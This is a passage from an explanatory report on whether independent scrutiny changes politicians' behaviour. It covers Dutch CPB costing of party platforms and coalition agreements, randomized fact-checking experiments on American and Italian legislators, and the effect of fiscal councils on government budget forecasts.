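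Canada's budget officer, another parliamentary official, estimates the cost of measures that a party selects and publishes each estimate only after the party has announced the measure. Cameron (2020), in *Independent Platform Costing*, thinks the law favours the parties' interests, but judges that in 2019, the first election under the system, voters got about as much information as a service designed for the public would have given them. In 2025, however, Askari, Khan and Page (2025), in *Where are the Costed Party Platforms?*, complained thirteen days before the vote that no party had yet published a costed platform. The Liberals published theirs on 19 April, during the four days of advance voting, and the Conservatives on 22 April, the day after advance voting closed. More than seven million Canadians had voted by then. When parties control the timing, an accurate costing can come too late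 for many voters.

British parties can't refuse to be scored by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, because its economists work from whatever the manifestos contain and don't ask permission. Bolhuis notes that their analyses are less detailed than the CPB's and that politicians regularly attack the figures. Parties protect themselves by giving the institute little to calculate. In 2024 its economists accused the Conservatives and Labour of a "conspiracy of silence" about the tax rises or spending cuts that either would face in office. In 2013 Labour, then in opposition, proposed letting the official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, audit its manifesto. The Conservative chancellor, George Osborne, turned the idea down, so British parties still can't get an official costing of their plans.

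## Whether costed Dutch promises survive into government

No Dutch party has the seats to govern alone, so whether politicians keep their costed promises depends on the joint programme they negotiate with other parties. For nine elections between 1986 and 2017, Bolhuis compared the costed plans of the parties that went on to govern with the CPB's later analysis of their coalition agreement. Coalitions usually moved spending and taxes in the direction their members had promised, and the budget balance came out close to plan. But they cut spending less than promised and gave households much less tax relief.

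### Comparing plans with agreements

The CPB kept no dataset of its costings, so Bolhuis compiled one by hand from eighteen reports. Because the bureau often changed what it published, only 32 items were consistent enough to follow. They cover spending, taxes, purchasing power and the economy as a whole. Each figure is a change against the baseline, so a coalition doesn't break a promise merely because the economy turns out worse than expected. Some series are short, with purchasing power covering only five elections and the split between taxes on households and on companies starting in 2002.

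Coalition partners promise different things, so the comparison needs a benchmark for a balanced compromise. Bolhuis used the average of the governing parties' costed plans, weighted by the seats each had just won. In 2017 the VVD had 33 of the coalition's 76 seats and ChristenUnie had five, so the VVD's plan counted for 43% of the average and ChristenUnie's for 7%. Small partners tend to get more than a proportional share, because the others can't govern without them.

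A correlation summarises how closely two series move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It would be close to 1 if coalitions raised spending most after elections in which their members had promised the largest increases, and cut it most after elections in which they had promised the largest cuts. It would be close to 0 if the promises did not help predict the coalition agreement, and negative if coalitions tended to do the opposite of what their members had promised.

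However, a constant gap does not affect a correlation. If every coalition had spent exactly €3 billion more than its members promised, the correlation would still be 1, so Bolhuis also reports the average difference between plans and agreements.

With only nine elections, the weak correlations in the thesis could be noise. By the usual test, a correlation across nine pairs of figures has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and one across five pairs about 0.88. The highest correlations in the thesis easily pass that test.

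### What the coalitions kept and what they changed

| Item | Correlation between plans and agreement | Average difference in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Total public spending | 0.95 | 0.39% of GDP higher |
| Total taxes and social contributions | 0.87 | 0.38% of GDP higher |
| Taxes on households (from 2002) | above 0.8 | 0.52% of GDP higher |
| Taxes on companies (from 2002) | −0.43 | 0.04% of GDP lower |
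| Social security spending | above 0.9 | 0.19% of GDP higher |
| Education spending | 0.42 | 0.08% of GDP lower |
| Government budget balance | above 0.9 | 0.07% of GDP worse |

Coalitions spent more than their member parties had promised, but they also taxed more to pay for it. The two differences were nearly equal, so the budget balance came out close to plan. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, put the average extra spending at €3 billion in 2018, when the thesis appeared. Voters could therefore rely on the costings to predict the deficit, but not their own tax bills.

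Almost all parties promise to cut taxes on households, but the average coalition delivered 0.52% of GDP less relief than its members' plans contained. Household taxes often went up. By contrast, excluding the 2002 coalition, the governing parties' plans would on average have raised company taxes by 0.13% of GDP, while their agreements lowered them by 0.09%. The negative correlation for companies is weak evidence of a general rule because there were so few elections, but the average change of direction is striking.

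Among the spending items, coalition agreements match party plans least closely on education. Governing parties nearly always want to spend more on it, then agree on less than they promised, especially when the budget outlook is poor. Bolhuis suggests that coalitions may be holding back education spending to make up for cuts they fail to make elsewhere, including in public administration, where agreements ended up 0.08% of GDP above the plans. Parties have a reason to include in their costed plans the largest cut to the government apparatus that the CPB will accept, which Bolhuis calls "free money".

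Some changes helped people who depend on the state. Benefit recipients' purchasing power grew by 0.37 percentage points more than the governing parties' plans implied, while high earners' grew by 0.17 points less. For benefit recipients the correlation was only 0.02, so the costed plans were almost no help in predicting how a particular coalition would treat them.

Bolhuis discusses several explanations for these patterns but does not test them. Each coalition partner can veto cuts that would hurt its own voters, and smaller cuts leave less money for tax relief. People also resent a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so it is safer for parties to drop a benefit cut and a tax cut together. Negotiators may discover that a saving is impractical. Parties may also treat the costed plan partly as an opening bid and ask for deeper cuts than they expect to get. Costing would then ensure that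 the plans add up, but not that parties intend to carry them out in full.

### Promises that follow the economy

Dutch budget policy is almost always procyclical: governments tighten budgets when the economy is weak and loosen them when it is strong, which amplifies economic swings. Before elections, a committee of senior civil servants, the Studiegroep Begrotingsruimte, advises on the budget balance that the next government should aim for. In weak years the committee recommends improving the balance, and coalitions improve it by less than recommended. In strong years it recommends keeping the balance stable, and coalitions let it get worse.

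Dutch parties evidently still had a deficit bias after three decades of costing. On average, coalitions aimed for a budget balance 0.46% of GDP worse than the committee advised. Agreements also tended to be looser when the economy was stronger, with a correlation of −0.65 between the strength of the economy in a government's first year and the change in the balance.

This pattern also makes the correlation of 0.95 for total spending weaker evidence that parties keep their promises. Before almost every election, the parties broadly agree on whether spending should rise or fall, depending on the state of the economy. A party that ignored its manifesto after the election and looked only at the latest forecast would often still move spending in the promised direction. We would therefore expect a high correlation if parties keep their promises, but also if the same forecast drives both documents.

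Coalitions respond strongly to new forecasts. The CPB can update its baseline during the talks, and Bolhuis found a correlation of 0.89 between changes in the forecast balance and changes in the coalition's budget effort. When the outlook got worse, negotiators added measures that had not been in their plans, but almost never enough to offset the whole decline. When it improved, they dropped some of the cuts they had promised. Some of these broken promises are defensible, since the old cuts may no longer make sense once the deficit has shrunk.

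Costing does not seem to have pushed the parties towards the same positions, which alone would have made coalition agreements easy to predict. Between 1986 and 2017 the differences between costed parties grew on 19 items and shrank on seven, partly because newer participants such as the Greens, the Socialists and the PVV had distinctive plans.

### A longer final phase of coalition talks

Bolhuis found no convincing evidence that costing speeds up coalition talks. Supporters often assume it does, because the negotiators already accept the same figures. Since 1986 the talks have been about 5% shorter overall than in earlier decades, but they have also involved fewer parties, 2.8 on average compared with 3.6. The final phase, which begins when the last informateur (the person who leads the negotiations) takes over, has become about 95% longer.

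Bolhuis thinks that parties now bargain in more detail because the costings give them more detail to bargain over. Negotiators also send draft agreements to the CPB and reopen the discussion after seeing the results, so they rely on the CPB when they decide which promises to drop. Much else changed in Dutch politics over the same decades, so costing may not be why negotiations have grown longer. Longer negotiations are also not necessarily worse, since the extra weeks may produce a more workable programme.

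### The 2025 plans and the 2026 agreement

The coalition that took office in February 2026 allows a new comparison, because all three member parties had costed plans. D66 won 26 seats, the VVD 22 and the CDA 18. The table compares the seat-weighted average of their plans in the October 2025 CPB report with the CPB and PBL analysis of the coalition agreement. All figures are changes from the baseline, for 2030 unless the row gives another period.

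| Item | D66 | VVD | CDA | Weighted average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending, € billion | +19.0 | −9.8 | +4.8 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| Health, € billion | −7.4 | −9.7 | −5.6 | −7.7 | −7.9 |
| Education, € billion | +5.1 | −1.5 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Defence, € billion | +6.3 | +6.3 | +6.3 | +6.3 | +8.1 |
| Social security, € billion | −0.2 | −4.3 | +0.7 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| Total taxes, € billion | +7.5 | −7.9 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +5.8 |
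| Taxes on households, € billion | −1.6 | −6.4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | +4.0 |
| Taxes on companies, € billion | +7.8 | −1.3 | +1.1 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Median purchasing power, % a year, 2027–2030 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Budget balance, % of GDP | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Government debt in 2060, % of GDP | +1 | −19 | +7 | −4 | +19 |

For health and education, the agreement matches the average of the parties' plans almost exactly. The health result is a real success for the costing, because all three parties had shown voters that they would spend several billion euros less than the baseline, and they then agreed to do so. The education match means much less, because the agreement matched none of the parties' individual plans. D66 had promised €5.1 billion extra and got less than a third of it, while the VVD had proposed a cut and agreed to an increase.

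The largest gap is in household taxes. None of the three plans raised them above the baseline, but the coalition will raise them by €4.0 billion. That is €6.8 billion more than the plans' weighted average, or roughly 0.5% of GDP, which is close to the average gap that Bolhuis found for earlier coalitions.

According to the CPB and PBL analysis, much of the increase comes from tax changes. Lower health spending reduces insurance premiums, but the coalition takes that saving back through higher income tax rates. In 2027 and 2028 it will also raise tax thresholds by less than inflation, which increases the tax people pay even without higher rates. The coalition calls this a "freedom contribution", and it coincides with a larger increase in defence spending than any of the three parties had costed.

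The baseline had also changed by the time the coalition wrote its agreement. In written answers to members of parliament, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), CPB staff calculated that taxes on households will rise by €15.8 billion between 2027 and 2030, including the baseline. The comparable increase was €3.0 billion in the VVD's plan, €7.8 billion in D66's and €9.4 billion in the CDA's. About €2.4 billion of the difference comes from the newer baseline. Households will still pay that part, but it would be unfair to count it as a broken promise.

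A few days before the cabinet took office, *New government's plans will reduce spending power* (DutchNews, 2026) reported that the coalition's policies would leave most people with slightly less to spend, and that low-income households would lose most. Median purchasing power will still grow by 0.2% a year, because the baseline includes 0.6% growth. But voters who had read the costings had seen no reduction in any of the three plans.

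The VVD's reversal on long-run debt is even clearer. Its plan would have lowered government debt in 2060 by 19% of GDP, and the agreement it signed will raise it by 19%. Defence spending will keep growing until 2035, the coalition plans large outlays on housing, climate and nitrogen between 2031 and 2040, and the savings on health care and pensions build up slowly. Climate and energy items alone account for 6.8% of GDP before any knock-on effects, according to the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*. In 2030, however, the deficit will be slightly smaller than under any of the three plans. Bolhuis found that earlier agreements also favoured the short term. They came close to the promised balance at the end of the cabinet's term but fell 0.67% of GDP short on long-term sustainability, mostly because of the 2010 and 2012 coalitions.

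The coalition will spend less than the weighted average of the three parties' plans and cut social security more deeply, although earlier coalitions usually did the reverse. The VVD openly said during the campaign that poverty would rise, and it will, though mainly because of the tax measures. The increase will be 0.2 percentage points, which is about the weighted average and far below the 0.9 points in the VVD's plan.

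Some promises did not survive even though all three parties had made them. All three had planned to cut taxes on income and labour, by between €3.7 billion and €23.7 billion compared with the baseline, but the coalition will raise them by €5.5 billion. All three had also planned more money for transport in 2030, but the agreement provides no net increase that year, although it includes €7 billion of extra infrastructure investment by 2035. Conversely, the coalition adopted a higher state pension age, which only the VVD among the three had costed.

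### From agreement to outcome

None of this shows that costed promises survive better than uncosted ones, because Bolhuis had no uncosted promises to compare them with. The LPF, which joined the government in 2002 without a costing, had made too few economic proposals to translate into the CPB's categories, so the benchmark for that year covers only its two coalition partners. The 2024 coalition is no better a test, since only one of its four members had a costed plan.

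In an article for the Montesquieu Instituut, Bolhuis describes a scholarly consensus that neutral costing makes parties less inclined to promise the impossible to win votes. But according to the thesis, researchers have done little empirical work on the effects of the Dutch tradition.

The figures are also totals for whole policy areas. A coalition could replace every health measure its members had promised with others that save the same amount and still match the costed plans exactly. Finding out whether a particular promise survived requires tracking that promise individually.

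Political scientists who study pledge fulfilment list the specific promises in a manifesto and check after the government's term whether it carried them out, fully or in part. The largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017) by Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in twelve countries, including the Netherlands. It found that many governing parties were highly likely to keep their promises, contrary to the popular view that parties routinely break them. Bolhuis cites Thomson's work as evidence that Dutch governing parties keep their promises fairly well.

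Thomson and colleagues explain differences between governing parties mainly by how far they have to share power. Parties that govern alone keep the most pledges, even without a parliamentary majority. A coalition party is more likely to keep a pledge if it holds the post of prime minister or if a partner has made a similar pledge. Dutch parties always govern in coalitions, so they start at a disadvantage unrelated to the CPB, and keeping fewer promises than British parties wouldn't show that costing is useless. If they keep more than parties in other coalition countries, the reason could be costing, detailed coalition agreements or a habit of compromise. One country with a long tradition of costing whole manifestos is not enough to separate these explanations.

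The current cabinet's agreement has already had some effect on the budget. The Raad van State, which independently reviews Dutch budgets, describes the cabinet's first spring budget memorandum as mainly a translation of the agreement in its *Voorjaarsrapportage 2026* (2026). But the three parties hold only 66 of the 150 seats, so they need opposition votes to pass any of it. Dutch cabinets can also fall long before their term ends, as they did in 2010 and 2023.

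A programme can also add up financially and still contain promises that nobody can carry out. DutchNews' *Coalition agreement makes too many unrealistic promises* (2026) reported a warning from the SCP, a Dutch social research institute, that the three parties risked damaging public trust by promising more than they could deliver. Its example was a plan to reduce the number of asylum seekers by pressing ahead with the previous government's emergency law.

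## What politicians say after they have been fact-checked

Fact-checking is the only form of scoring described so far that researchers have tested in experiments on politicians themselves. Fact-checkers examine only a tiny part of what politicians say, so they can choose that part at random, whereas nobody can randomly choose which Dutch parties' plans the CPB will cost.

Few experiments have tested how fact-checking affects politicians. *Playing the long game*, a review by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, identified only one that was peer-reviewed. Researchers have since replicated an American study and run a more ambitious experiment in Italy.

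### Warning letters in nine American states

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, varied which politicians got a reminder that fact-checkers were watching, because they could not choose whom fact-checkers would examine. They studied 1,169 state legislators in nine states where PolitiFact, which rates statements from "True" to "Pants on Fire", had a local partner. During the 2012 election campaign, they sent 392 randomly chosen legislators three letters about the damage a bad rating could do, with two "Pants on Fire" verdicts as examples. One question in the letters, quoted in Nyhan and Reifler's *The Effects of Fact-Checking Threat* (2013), was whether legislators would lose their seats after fact-checkers exposed a false statement.

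Another 386 legislators got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. The researchers sent these letters in case people behave better just because they know they are being studied. The remaining 391 legislators got nothing. These two groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. Between the first mailing and election day, they looked for two signs of inaccuracy, a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse and a news article or blog post that questioned a specific claim.

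| Legislators with at least one | Warned (392) | Not warned (777) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
| Claim questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

On the combined measure, warned legislators were about 55% less likely to face criticism. Five of the 392 did, compared with about eleven if the letters had had no effect, so the result depends on about six people. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the letters had no effect.

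The result also depends on the choice of test. Nyhan and Reifler expected the letters to help, so they used one-sided tests, which count only a fall in criticism as evidence of an effect. The more common two-sided test doubles these p-values, leaving none of the three below the conventional threshold of 0.05, although the combined measure is close, at 0.056.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) object in *Fact-Checking Politicians* that the effect on fact-checkers' own ratings was not statistically significant. They add that the same letter announced a research project, mentioned PolitiFact's presence in the state and stated that "politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk". A legislator who became more careful may have been reacting to a threat from two academics. The warnings were evidently unwelcome. Nyhan and Reifler enclosed a postcard for recipients to sign and return,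 and only 21% of the warned legislators did so, compared with 34% of those who got the neutral letter.

The outcome measures are a bigger problem, because a legislator whose false claims nobody noticed counts as accurate. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during the study. Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that the warned legislators spoke less or got less press coverage, but they acknowledge that these legislators may have made fewer specific claims. They could not test this without reading the statements themselves.

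*Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (Ma, 2023), a later replication, used a similar treatment based on a partnership between local media and fact-checkers. It examined the accuracy of legislators' tweets around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial and found limited evidence of an effect, even among legislators in the media markets that the partnership covered. An impeachment is a hard test because legislators have strong reasons to repeat their party's line whatever a fact-checker might write. Still, the letters are weak evidence that a general warning makes politicians more accurate.

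### The Italian lottery

Mattozzi and colleagues tested fact-checking by persuading Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking organisation, to choose its targets at random. Pagella Politica has checked politicians since 2012 and is the only organisation in Italy that regularly checks ordinary members of parliament as well as party leaders. The researchers followed 55 MPs for sixteen weeks, from March to July 2021. They left out ministers and party leaders, partly because Pagella Politica had to promise not to check anybody in the sample outside the experiment, which it could hardly have done for politicians as prominent as the prime minister.

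The lottery ran in each of the ten middle weeks. The researchers collected everything that four news agencies had reported the MPs saying the week before, and software picked out statements that someone could check against facts or figures. Pagella Politica's staff rated these on a five-point scale, counting "half false" or worse as incorrect. The researchers then drew one MP at random from those with at least one incorrect statement, and one of that MP's incorrect statements.

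Pagella Politica published its verdict on the Monday and tagged the MP in two tweets. The researchers also paid for online video ads about the verdict in the two postcodes around parliament, so that other MPs would know about it. No MP could be drawn twice. By the end, ten MPs had received a public verdict and 45 had not.

One of the ten was Fabio Rampelli of the right-wing Brothers of Italy, who said on 21 April that the airline Alitalia's brand was worth a billion euros. Pagella Politica rated this "mostly false", because estimates ranged from about €50 million to €70 million. A day earlier, he had said that most of the government's anti-Covid measures in the past year had been ineffective for health and "deadly for our economy". This accusation was much more serious, but the researchers classed it as uncheckable.

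Politicians say more in some weeks than in others, so comparing the ten MPs before and after their verdicts could mislead. The researchers therefore compared the change in each MP's statements with the change over the same weeks among MPs without a verdict. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the verdicts. The groups showed no sign of diverging in the weeks beforehand.

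Before the verdicts, the ten MPs made an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. A verdict lowered that by an estimated 0.38, more than half. Mattozzi and colleagues describe the same fall as over a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the weekly numbers vary. The fall looks smaller in standard deviations because a few MPs made many incorrect statements, while in most weeks most of the ten made none.

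The effect lasted for up to eight weeks, but the researchers could follow only about half of the ten MPs for that long because they stopped collecting statements three weeks after the last verdict.

### How much ten politicians can show

MPs could enter the lottery only after a week in which they had made an incorrect statement. Such weeks are often unusually bad, so the next one would probably have been better even without a verdict. To see how much this mattered, Mattozzi and colleagues pretended that Pagella Politica had checked other MPs from the same week's draw. They tried 1,100 combinations, and none produced a fall as large as the real one.

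But the other MPs' incorrect statements also fell after their bad weeks, on average by a little less than half as much as the ten's. Part of the reported effect may therefore be a return to normal. When the researchers compared the ten only with other MPs who had been in the draw, the estimate shrank from 0.38 to 0.27 fewer incorrect statements a week. The smaller estimate is probably fairer, and it is still a fall of about 40%.

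Ten politicians is also a small sample, and they were not typical. Seven were on the right and nine were in parties that the researchers classify as populist, because MPs from those parties made more of the incorrect statements that qualified them for the draw. The result may hold for other politicians, but the experiment provides little evidence about those who rarely say anything false.

Mattozzi and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other datasets, a pilot experiment in autumn 2020 and a study of Pagella Politica's ordinary work. Both gave similar results. The pilot, of 69 politicians, showed 0.40 fewer incorrect statements a week. The three datasets together include only 20 politicians who received a negative verdict.

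The public registry entry for the experiment by Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2022) is dated six months after the fieldwork. The date matters because researchers register their plans to show that they did not choose their outcomes after seeing the data. The authors state, however, that they submitted their plan before they began. The entry lists the truthfulness of statements and the number of checkable statements as outcomes, and the paper reports both.

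### Fewer false statements, but no more true ones

A politician who stops saying something false can correct it, say nothing, or say something vaguer. Only a correction gives voters more accurate information. The Italian researchers could tell these responses apart because they had collected all the MPs' statements, including the ones nobody could check.

| Statements per MP per week | Before the verdict | Estimated change | Statistical evidence |
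|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 | Fairly strong (p < 0.05) |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 | None |
| Checkable (correct and incorrect) | 1.73 | −0.42 | None |
| All statements | 52.2 | −6.5 | Weak (p < 0.1) |
| Uncheckable (by subtraction) | 50.4 | −6.1 | Not tested separately |

Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that fact-checking neither increases nor reduces the number of correct statements MPs make, but their estimate is imprecise and compatible with a rise or a fall of about half. The pilot gives some reason to suspect a fall. In conference slides, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2023) reported that checkable statements in the pilot fell by 0.80 a week, twice the fall in incorrect ones. If so, the MPs in the pilot also made about 0.40 fewer correct statements a week, perhaps because they had become wary of citing figures in general.

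The researchers' best-known conclusion is that politicians partly replace incorrect statements with silence or with claims that nobody can verify. The evidence for silence is stronger. The ten MPs made about 12% fewer statements of all kinds, and on these averages they also made fewer uncheckable ones. Uncheckable statements grew only as a share of the total, from about 96.7% to 97.1%. The probability that an MP would make any checkable statement in a given week fell by 15 percentage points, from 63%, but with so few politicians even that could be due to chance. It is reasonable to say that fact-checked politicians become vaguer if that means they offer less to check, but not if it means they make more uncheckable statements.

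The small share of statements that could be checked stands out more. Across the three sets of data, only 2,257 of 62,918 statements, or 3.6%, were identified as verifiable, and a fifth of those were incorrect. The software missed some verifiable statements, so the true share is somewhat higher. In an earlier version of the paper, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2022) reported that the software found about 61% of such statements in testing. Even so, more than nine-tenths of what these MPs said probably could not be fact-checked.

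Corrections are rare, which fits the experience of Michael Dobbs, who founded the *Washington Post*'s fact-checking column. The 2023 slides quote him as writing that candidates rarely admit to a mistake or an untruth. The most they usually did was stop repeating it, which he saw happen in perhaps 20–30% of cases.

Mattozzi and colleagues argue that the shift to vague statements is likely to benefit voters if they find unverifiable claims less convincing than verifiable ones. The 2022 version of the paper called the overall effect ambiguous, since voters can hold politicians to account only for statements that someone can check. If Rampelli stops citing the Alitalia figure and simply calls the government's policy a disaster, he makes one fewer false claim, but voters know no more about the airline.

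### Why politicians react

Mattozzi and colleagues found that a verdict changed the behaviour of the MP who received it, but not of MPs from the same party or parliamentary committee. The reason isn't obvious, because Pagella Politica can check any MP at any time, so the others could learn just as much about the risk from the verdict. The advertisements around parliament had publicised the verdicts to them, so the MPs who were checked probably weren't just responding to a reminder that fact-checkers exist. This may also help explain why warning letters worked less clearly in the United States.

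The researchers doubt that the MPs had made honest mistakes and learned to be more careful, because a more careful MP might be expected to make more correct statements. MPs who had received a negative verdict in the previous year also reacted at least as strongly as the others, although they had already had a chance to learn. The MPs are also unlikely to have expected another check soon, since only 11 of the 55 had ever received more than one negative verdict, and the typical gap between two was 98 days.

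Mattozzi and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that each further negative verdict hurts a politician more than the one before. Voters may forgive one false claim and lose patience after several. A politician may also worry about promotion or a later job in business, or dislike being publicly called a liar. This would explain why a verdict matters most to the politician who has just received one, and why politicians with a recent record of negative verdicts react strongly.

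The evidence for this is thin. Only two of the ten MPs had received a negative verdict in the previous year, so comparing them with the other eight shows little. The 2022 version compared seven MPs whom Pagella Politica had checked at some point with three it had never checked, and found the same result, but that evidence is not much stronger. At a 2023 forum, the economist Sergei Guriev called the study "very important and very convincing" but found its account of the mechanisms confusing (Guriev 2023). He also asked whether the effect would last once politicians had read the paper. An MP who learns that vague statements escape checking could avoid a verdict by being vague.

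Voters seem to punish falsehoods when they hear about them. *The Reputational Penalty* (Ausubel, Davies and Porter, 2025) reports three studies on claims about abortion, in which fact-checks worsened people's opinion of the political figures who had spread false claims but did not change people's views on abortion policy. But few Italian voters would have seen the verdicts, since Pagella Politica had only about 25,000 followers on Twitter and 55,000 on Instagram in 2022. If the MPs feared for their reputations, they were probably thinking more of journalists, colleagues and party leaders than of the public. Dutch parties also seem to submit to costing mainly because of what other politicians would think if they refused.

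Public correction on its own does not make people more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes that users of the social network X write under misleading posts. These notes appear once contributors with different viewpoints agree that they help. The study followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after each correction. On average, people posted as much as before, and their posts were no less misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading records posted about 10% more after a correction, and there were signs that they posted more misleading things too.

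The X study covered accounts of all kinds, and most users of X have less to lose than a member of parliament. A note from other users may also carry less weight than a verdict from an organisation that journalists read. The two studies are therefore compatible, but the results from X suggest that the Italian effect depended on which politicians Pagella Politica checked. A politician whose supporters enjoy a fight with fact-checkers might react more like the worst accounts on X. Party leaders are the most likely to be in that position, and the Italian sample left them out.

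### From fact-checks to costings

No experiment has tested costing on politicians, so how far these findings apply to it is a matter of inference. The Italian experiment also measured only the effect of one more verdict in a country that already has fact-checkers, so it can't show how Italian politicians would behave if there were none.

The finding most likely to carry over to costing is that politicians react to a neutral body's public verdict even when few voters see it. Costing is less likely than fact-checking to make politicians vaguer, at least in the plans they submit, because the CPB will not calculate a measure until the party has made it specific. The timing also differs. An MP learns of a fact-check after making the claim in public and can then only defend, correct or drop it, whereas a party sees its draft costing in private and can change its plan without admitting a mistake.

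Parties can still avoid scrutiny in ways that resemble what the Italian MPs did. They can refuse to be costed, which is like staying silent, or publish a manifesto with hardly any figures, which is like making a statement that can't be checked. The Italian result probably applies most directly to Britain, where parties can leave out the figures that the Institute for Fiscal Studies would need.

Costing might also help fact-checkers by making more claims checkable. When 50Plus promised in 2017 to lower the state pension age at no cost, anybody could see that the promise was wrong, because the CPB had already costed the measure for other parties. Without that figure, the claim would have been a matter of opinion, much like Rampelli's remark about the Covid measures.

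## Whether governments forecast more truthfully when watched

Dutch parties have to use the CPB's economic projection in their costings, but a government that writes its own forecast can make its plans look affordable by assuming faster growth. Governments tend to make smaller forecasting errors in countries with an independent forecaster or fiscal council, but it is hard to show that the oversight is the reason. Limits on deficits also seem to encourage optimistic forecasts and borrowing that is kept out of the deficit figures.

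### How optimism balances a budget

Suppose a country produces €1,000 billion a year, and its government collects 40% of that in taxes, all of which it spends. If officials expect growth of 2% a year, they can plan €24 billion of extra spending for the third year and still forecast a balanced budget. If they expected 1%, they would have room for only €12 billion. The table shows what happens when they plan for 2% and the economy grows by 1%.

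| Third year, € billion | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,061 | 1,030 |
| Tax revenue | 424 | 412 |
| Spending | 424 | 424 |
| Budget balance | 0 | −12 |
| Budget balance, % of GDP | 0 | −1.2 |

The forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, here 0 − (−1.2), or 1.2% of GDP. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. A single positive error isn't a sign of bad faith, because nobody predicts every recession. But over many years, errors in both directions should roughly cancel out, so forecasters whose errors stay positive on average have an optimism bias.

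A lasting bias may not be deliberate. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that European governments tend to expect booms to continue. When output was 1% above its trend, budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 0.6% of GDP for the next year and 1.9% for three years ahead. An official who sincerely believes a boom will last makes the same error as one who wants to spend the money.

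Some governments' forecasts have been too pessimistic. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Such forecasts are inaccurate too, but they don't help ministers promise more than the country can pay for.

### Forecasts under the euro's deficit limit

Frankel and Schreger collected official budget forecasts from 24 countries with at least a decade of data, 17 of them in Europe. On average the forecasts were too optimistic at every horizon, and more so in Europe.

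| Average error in the budget balance, % of GDP | All 24 countries | 17 European countries |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Two years ahead | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| Three years ahead | 1.90 | 2.4 |

Growth forecasts account for much of this. *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, finds that EU governments overestimated growth three years ahead by about one percentage point on average. More optimistic forecasts also tended to go with weaker budgets.

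The euro area's fiscal rules, which limit deficits to 3% of GDP, may have made over-optimistic forecasting worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, euro governments only once forecast a deficit above the limit two years ahead. Yet euro countries broke the limit more often than the non-euro European countries in the sample. Euro governments already over the limit were the most optimistic. They overestimated the next year's budget balance by about 1.7% of GDP more than non-euro governments with similarly large deficits did, and the gap was over 2% for forecasts two years ahead. The financial crisis, which hit several euro countries especially hard, probably inflates these figures. Still, the rules give governments a reason to forecast small deficits, because admitting to a large one can bring a reprimand.

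Frankel and Schreger then compared governments in 15 EU countries with and without an independent body that published its own budget forecasts. Among euro countries over the 3% limit, those with such a body had a smaller bias, by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead.

For euro members in general, they report a reduction in optimism of more than 2% of GDP. This overstates the difference between euro members with and without independent forecasts, because it is measured against countries outside the euro, where independent forecasts went with more optimism, by about 1% of GDP. For a country with a balanced budget and output on trend, their coefficients imply that euro members with independent forecasts were less optimistic than other euro members by about 1.3% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% two years ahead.

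According to Frankel and Schreger, no EU government was legally required to use the independent figures. If these bodies did improve official forecasts, they probably did so by embarrassing governments, because an optimistic forecast stands out more next to a cautious one.

But a country whose politicians value honest forecasts may be more likely to create an independent body, and would have forecast carefully without one. Frankel and Schreger acknowledge this. They mainly compare countries, so they can't separate the effect of the institution from the habits of the country that set it up.

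Comparing forecasters within one country avoids that problem, because they all face the same economy. Frankel and Schreger cite a 2000 study in which Frendreis and Tatalovich found that the US president's budget office forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the CBO or the central bank. This is good evidence that independent forecasters do better, but it doesn't show that their presence improves the government's own forecasts.

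### Before and after a fiscal council

Another approach is to compare each country with itself before and after it created a council. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) does this for 27 EU countries, using the forecasts that governments have sent to Brussels since 1999. The method removes the effects of lasting differences between countries, such as a tradition of careful budgeting, and of shocks that hit all countries in the same year. The budget results below are for the primary balance, which excludes interest payments.

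| Forecast error | Estimated change with a council | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about growth, percentage points | −0.34 | None |
| Optimism about the budget, % of GDP | −0.74 | None |
| Size of the growth error, percentage points | +0.25 | None |
| Size of the budget error, % of GDP | −1.13 | Weak (p < 0.1) |

The last two rows show the size of errors, whether optimistic or pessimistic. The clearest result is therefore that budget forecasts became more accurate, by about two-thirds of the average error. The evidence that they became less optimistic is weaker. An effect on optimism of 0.64% of GDP was statistically significant at the 10% level only when Beetsma and colleagues looked at whether a council had existed two years earlier.

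They suggest that councils matter more for budget forecasts than for growth forecasts because few other organisations have the information to forecast a country's tax revenue and spending in detail. Many organisations forecast growth, so a finance ministry that strays far from the consensus stands out.

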